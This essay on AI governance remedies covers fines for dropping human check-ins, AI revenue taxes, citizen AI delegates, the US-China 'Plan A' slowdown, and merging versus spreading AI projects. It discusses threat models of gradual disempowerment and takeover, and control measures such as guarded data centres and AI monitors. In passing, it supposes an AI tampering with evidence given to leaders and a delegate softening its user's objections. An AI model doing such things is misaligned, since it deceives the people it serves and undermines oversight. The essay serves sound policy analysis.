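A board in the Production Web could have excellent evaluators and honest advice and still lose its customers if it acted on what it learned. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch considers two kinds of remedy. One is to ensure that every company and AI system strongly prefers not to push people aside. The other is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He calls both "arguably necessary".

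He describes the second remedy as a problem of *mechanism design*, the study of rules under which people pursuing their own interests produce an acceptable result. The two companies with loyal advisers are a simple example. Each earned more by dropping its alignment check-ins, whatever the other did, but both did worse than if neither had.

Now suppose a regulator fines any company that drops its check-ins. With a fine of 2, a company that drops them while its rival keeps them earns 2 (4 minus the fine) instead of 3. If both drop them, each company loses 1 (1 minus the fine), whereas it would have earned nothing by keeping its own. Each company does better by keeping its check-ins whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. Any fine above 1 has this effect if the regulator catches every offender. If it catches only half, the fine has to be above 2.

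A real regulator wouldn't know these numbers. Critch says researchers still need to work out how much pressure is tolerable in each industry, and what evidence would convince companies and others that a new arrangement was more cooperative. The fine also doesn't affect a rival in a country that doesn't impose one.

Critch's later work suggests another approach, building up industries that need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes his 2024 post on why he works on AI for healthcare. He gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control and die out, and placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. He expected the last survivors to die in the following decade from pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three. The cause would be automating industries that can together sustain an economy without people.

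Work in healthcare fits that concern because hospitals need patients to stay in business. A company that makes money by keeping people healthy has a commercial reason to object when a factory poisons their water, even if AI does all of the company's work. A large health industry could give part of an automated economy a financial interest in human survival.

But if people lost their wages, the industry would depend on governments or on patients who owned assets to pay for treatment, and it might lose its incentive to serve everyone else. It would also need enough influence to restrain industries that gain from using the same land and water. Critch's choice of work might help a little, but many other people would have to make the same choice to change the direction of an economy.

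### Four ways to protect human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes four kinds of remedies: measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human control, and aligning whole systems of people and machines. Kulveit and his co-authors admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process they describe.

Kulveit and his co-authors propose, among other measures, tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. Statistical agencies would have to define a major decision, and companies would have to report who made it. A company could have a director sign whatever the AI proposed, which would improve the figures without giving people more control. Recording how often directors overrule the AI, and whether the company can carry out their decisions, would be more informative. Even then, the researchers don't yet know how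 to distinguish AI that helps people decide from AI that displaces them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests limiting AI's influence through a progressive tax on the revenue it generates, with some of the money subsidising human work in important sectors. Parliaments and finance ministries would have to act. Suppose a clerk costs a company $50,000 a year and an AI system can do the same work for $10,000. A $15,000 tax on the AI's work and a $15,000 subsidy for the clerk would cut the saving from $40,000 to $10,000. The company would still save money by replacing the clerk, but it would be under less pressure to do so quickly.

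A company could also move the work to a country without the tax. Kulveit and his co-authors warn that the more a limit costs, the more reason companies have to get around it. If only some countries adopted limits, the richest economies might be those whose people had the least influence. They therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Using the tax to pay people an income would also shift the burden to the state.

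AI delegates could strengthen people's control. A tenant's delegate might read a long housing bill overnight, explain how it would affect her and submit her objections the next morning. Developers would have to build delegates that represent their users faithfully, and governments would have to make them available to everyone. The tenant would need assurance that her delegate wasn't softening her objections to please a developer that also sold AI to landlords. But a government that no longer needed tenants' work or taxes could still ignore their objections, however well argued.

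For whole systems, the proposal is a research programme in "ecosystem alignment", which would study how human values can survive in a civilisation of interacting people, institutions and AI systems. Research funders would have to bring together economists, ecologists and AI researchers, among others. There is no agreed picture of success, and the institutions could change faster than anyone could study them. Researchers might eventually learn which taxes or delegates would work, but the programme gives a government little to do this year.

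### The plan to delay superintelligence

All four categories would work better if countries acted together. Leaders have to choose to make an international agreement, but once it exists, it changes the incentives of everyone it covers, including later leaders who would have preferred to race.

In July 2026, Axios' *First look* reported on a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote as a recommendation, though they regard the effects it describes as predictions. They call it Plan A. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments make it in the late 2020s and carry it out in four steps:

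1. They take joint control of the supply of AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They locate existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide. The forecasters estimate that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can see what the other is doing.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it at the same rate in both countries.

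AI companies also have to publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should share "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. A company that made a breakthrough would then have less of a lead to protect, and dozens of others could catch up.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that lets the United States and China take the time they need for safety without worrying that the other will cut corners. The deal changes their choices as the fine changes the two companies' choices. But no regulator has authority over both countries, so each has to be able to punish the other. The forecasters call this "mutually assured compute destruction". Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a version in which the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and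 its chips stop running unless China regularly sends them encrypted messages.

Astral Codex Ten argues that China has reasons to accept the deal, because its leaders share American fears about losing control and are behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. The American side is harder to explain, because the forecasters simply assume a wise and far-sighted government. Their scenario can test whether the deal would work but not how likely a president is to propose it, so the plan also depends on a leader's choice. In tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, Kokotajlo predicts that a US president will one day panic about AI, and hopes that people will already be discussing ideas like Plan A by then.

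According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), the forecast gives Plan A a 3–15% chance and Plan D, in which America races to superintelligence under light rules, a 25–50% chance. The other options are a US-led coalition against China, strict American safety rules that use up the country's lead, and a worldwide moratorium.

### Why the delay can't last

A longer delay would give researchers more time, but the deal becomes less reliable over time. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, as the Iran nuclear deal did after barely two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips could use them to build a decisive advantage, though the forecasters think this would take more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, someone could eventually train a dangerous system on hardware small enough to hide anywhere.

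Plan A lets AI advance to about the level of the most brilliant people by the mid-2030s, then holds it there while researchers work on alignment. They keep the AI systems in guarded data centres and use AI from other companies and countries to monitor them.

If the deal broke down halfway, the world might be worse off than if nobody had signed it. Forethought compares the chips that accumulate during a slowdown to dry tinder, because AI could suddenly improve much faster once countries were free to use them. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If extinction were already 99% likely, a faster takeoff could hardly make things worse. But if it were 10% likely, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have kept progress slow, a broken deal could make extinction much more likely.

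Qubit reports that members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10–30%. The chance of a takeover that left people alive would add to that, but the figure is still much closer to Forethought's second case than its first. By the forecasters' own estimates, the failure of the deal would be very dangerous. They rely on countries' threats to each other's data centres to prevent this, since a country that broke the deal would lose the chips it needed to race.

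In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that vulnerable data centres would keep the peace. He also objects that Mongolia and Canada, which would host them, have their own interests. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands do too, and each could demand security guarantees or exemptions in return for cooperating. In practice, the deal could need the consent of a dozen leaders rather than two.

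The slowdown also does not address much of the gradual disempowerment argument. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Astral Codex Ten describes a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. People would be extremely rich, but within a few years their government would no longer need their work and would pay nearly all their income.

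Unequal growth could also revive competition. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. The scenario handles this by confining the fastest growth to special zones that both countries monitor. In domestic politics, trustworthy AI advisers help by persuading voters and politicians to choose good policies. Around 2040, people also give aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. This could protect them from reckless leaders if the AI is as trustworthy as the forecasters hope, but if it isn't, people will have given up the controls they would need to correct it.

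### Merging AI projects or spreading AI widely

Some proposals would reduce racing by reducing the number of competitors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what would happen if the American government brought AGI development into one project under its direct control, perhaps through the Defense Production Act. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, though the programme's purpose was to win the race with China.

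Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system in a given year. The chance that at least one will is 5% with one developer, 40% with ten, and 79% with thirty. A single project could also use its lead to work on safety without losing customers to a domestic rival, as OpenBrain does after the President gives it the computing power of its competitors.

But if that project succeeded, a few people would control the most powerful technology in the world, even if the AI were perfectly loyal. Merging the projects would therefore make the world more like a decision-centred scenario, in which the outcome depends on who sits on one committee. It might also frighten China into racing harder. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) criticised people for planning such mergers without first analysing whether one project would be better than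 several.

Spreading AI widely has the opposite strengths. If thirty companies in ten countries have similar systems, none can easily dominate the rest, and a person whose government neglects her may find help elsewhere. But one company's refusal to take a dangerous step achieves very little. Someone could steal a system from more places, and any board that keeps its human managers risks losing business to more competitors. These conditions are closer to those of the Production Web.

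Plan A is meant to avoid this choice by centralising control of chips while spreading the AI that runs on them. Many companies would train and sell similar systems, but only in data centres that both governments could inspect. In the discussion under *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a Plan A co-author accepts that the two governments could start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but replies that other plans carry the same danger and that Plan A at least puts advanced AI in more hands and lets the public see more of what companies do.

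Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that governments already control the factories that make drugs such as Xanax without oppressing everyone else. Regulating chip factories should be easier, because there are fewer of them. This is a good answer to the fear that officials would have to search people's homes. The comparison is less reassuring about political power, because very few people depend on a Xanax factory for their income. By 2035 in Plan A, nearly everyone would depend on data centres that two governments could switch off.

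The other measures involve trade-offs too, though some are much smaller.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Failure it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Better information for leaders | They keep using a dangerous system because the evidence is unclear | False confidence, if the AI has tampered with the evidence |
| Protection for whistleblowers | A few people hide a danger from everyone else | A faster race, if leaks reveal technical secrets |
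| Outside evaluators | A company judges its own safety | Complacency, if the evaluators miss something |
| More members on deciding bodies | A small group seizes power | Slow decisions in an emergency |
| Alignment research in leading companies | AI systems take control | Concentration of power in the systems' owners |
| Fines for dropping human checks | Companies automate because their rivals do | Loss of business to countries without fines |
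| Taxes on AI revenue | People lose work and income | Dependence on the state |
| AI delegates for citizens | People can't keep up with automated institutions | Dependence on the delegates' developers |
| Merging AI projects | Companies race one another | Concentration of power, and perhaps a harder race between countries |
| Spreading AI widely | One company or government dominates | Misuse, and competition that no single actor can slow |
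| A verified slowdown by America and China | Countries race one another | Joint control by two governments, and a sudden takeoff if the deal collapses |
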